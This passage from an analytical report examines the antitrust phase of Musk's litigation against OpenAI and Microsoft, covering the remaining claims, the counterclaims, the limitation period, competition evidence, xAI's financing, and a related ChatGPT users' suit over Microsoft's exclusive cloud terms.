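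Eight claims against Microsoft remained for phase two. On 22 May 2026, Savitt described the remaining claims as being against OpenAI, which had asked the judge to dismiss them. He represented OpenAI, so his description does not mean that Microsoft was out of the case. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026), published on 10 July, still listed both companies as targets of the antitrust claims.

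Swift and Wilts also reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider those claims. The order may have refused OpenAI's request to dismiss them or ended the suspension of phase two. Either would let Musk continue, but would not mean that he had proved anything against Microsoft.

On 10 August, Musk answered 127 allegations in OpenAI's counterclaims, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). He denied having been "incensed" when he left OpenAI's board in 2018, and he accused the OpenAI defendants of behaving too badly to deserve the court's help. His answer is the last known step in the case and is consistent with phase two having restarted. Microsoft has little to gain or lose from the counterclaims because they are between OpenAI and Musk's side.

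Microsoft cannot rely on the time limit again against the antitrust claims. A plaintiff normally has four years to bring a federal antitrust claim for damages, and xAI sued in November 2024 over pressure that OpenAI and Microsoft allegedly put on investors the month before. Successful private plaintiffs can also recover three times their losses. But the antitrust claims do not depend on a charitable trust, so they are a less natural basis for undoing OpenAI's restructuring.

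The first trial also produced evidence that will help Microsoft in phase two. On the day of the verdict, Swift (2026) reported Gonzalez Rogers saying that one thing she had taken from the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Witnesses had spent three weeks describing how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to catch up with Google. Microsoft's lawyer Jay Jurata told The American Lawyer that the partnership had made OpenAI one of the most successful AI companies and Microsoft more competitive. In an antitrust case, that would be an argument that the partnership had increased competition.

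Her remark was not a ruling on the antitrust claims, and an industry can have several strong competitors and still contain an illegal agreement between two of them. xAI's narrower complaint is that OpenAI and Microsoft told investors not to fund it, and evidence about Google does not rebut that. xAI's own success weakens its case more. It had raised more than $11 billion by March 2025 and has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which by May 2026 was preparing an IPO that could be larger than OpenAI's. xAI might still prove that it lost a particular investment in 2024, but it would struggle to prove that anyone had shut it out of the market for capital.

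The April amendment also helps Microsoft here, because a court has less reason to forbid exclusive terms that the companies have already given up. But it does not cancel claims for losses that xAI says it suffered before the amendment.

A group of ChatGPT users has also sued Microsoft over those terms, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge in California had dismissed the users' antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. The ruling, issued no later than September 2026, does not bind Gonzalez Rogers, and consumers have to prove a different injury than a competitor such as xAI would. But it left Microsoft defending a lawsuit over exclusive cloud rights that it had given up months earlier.
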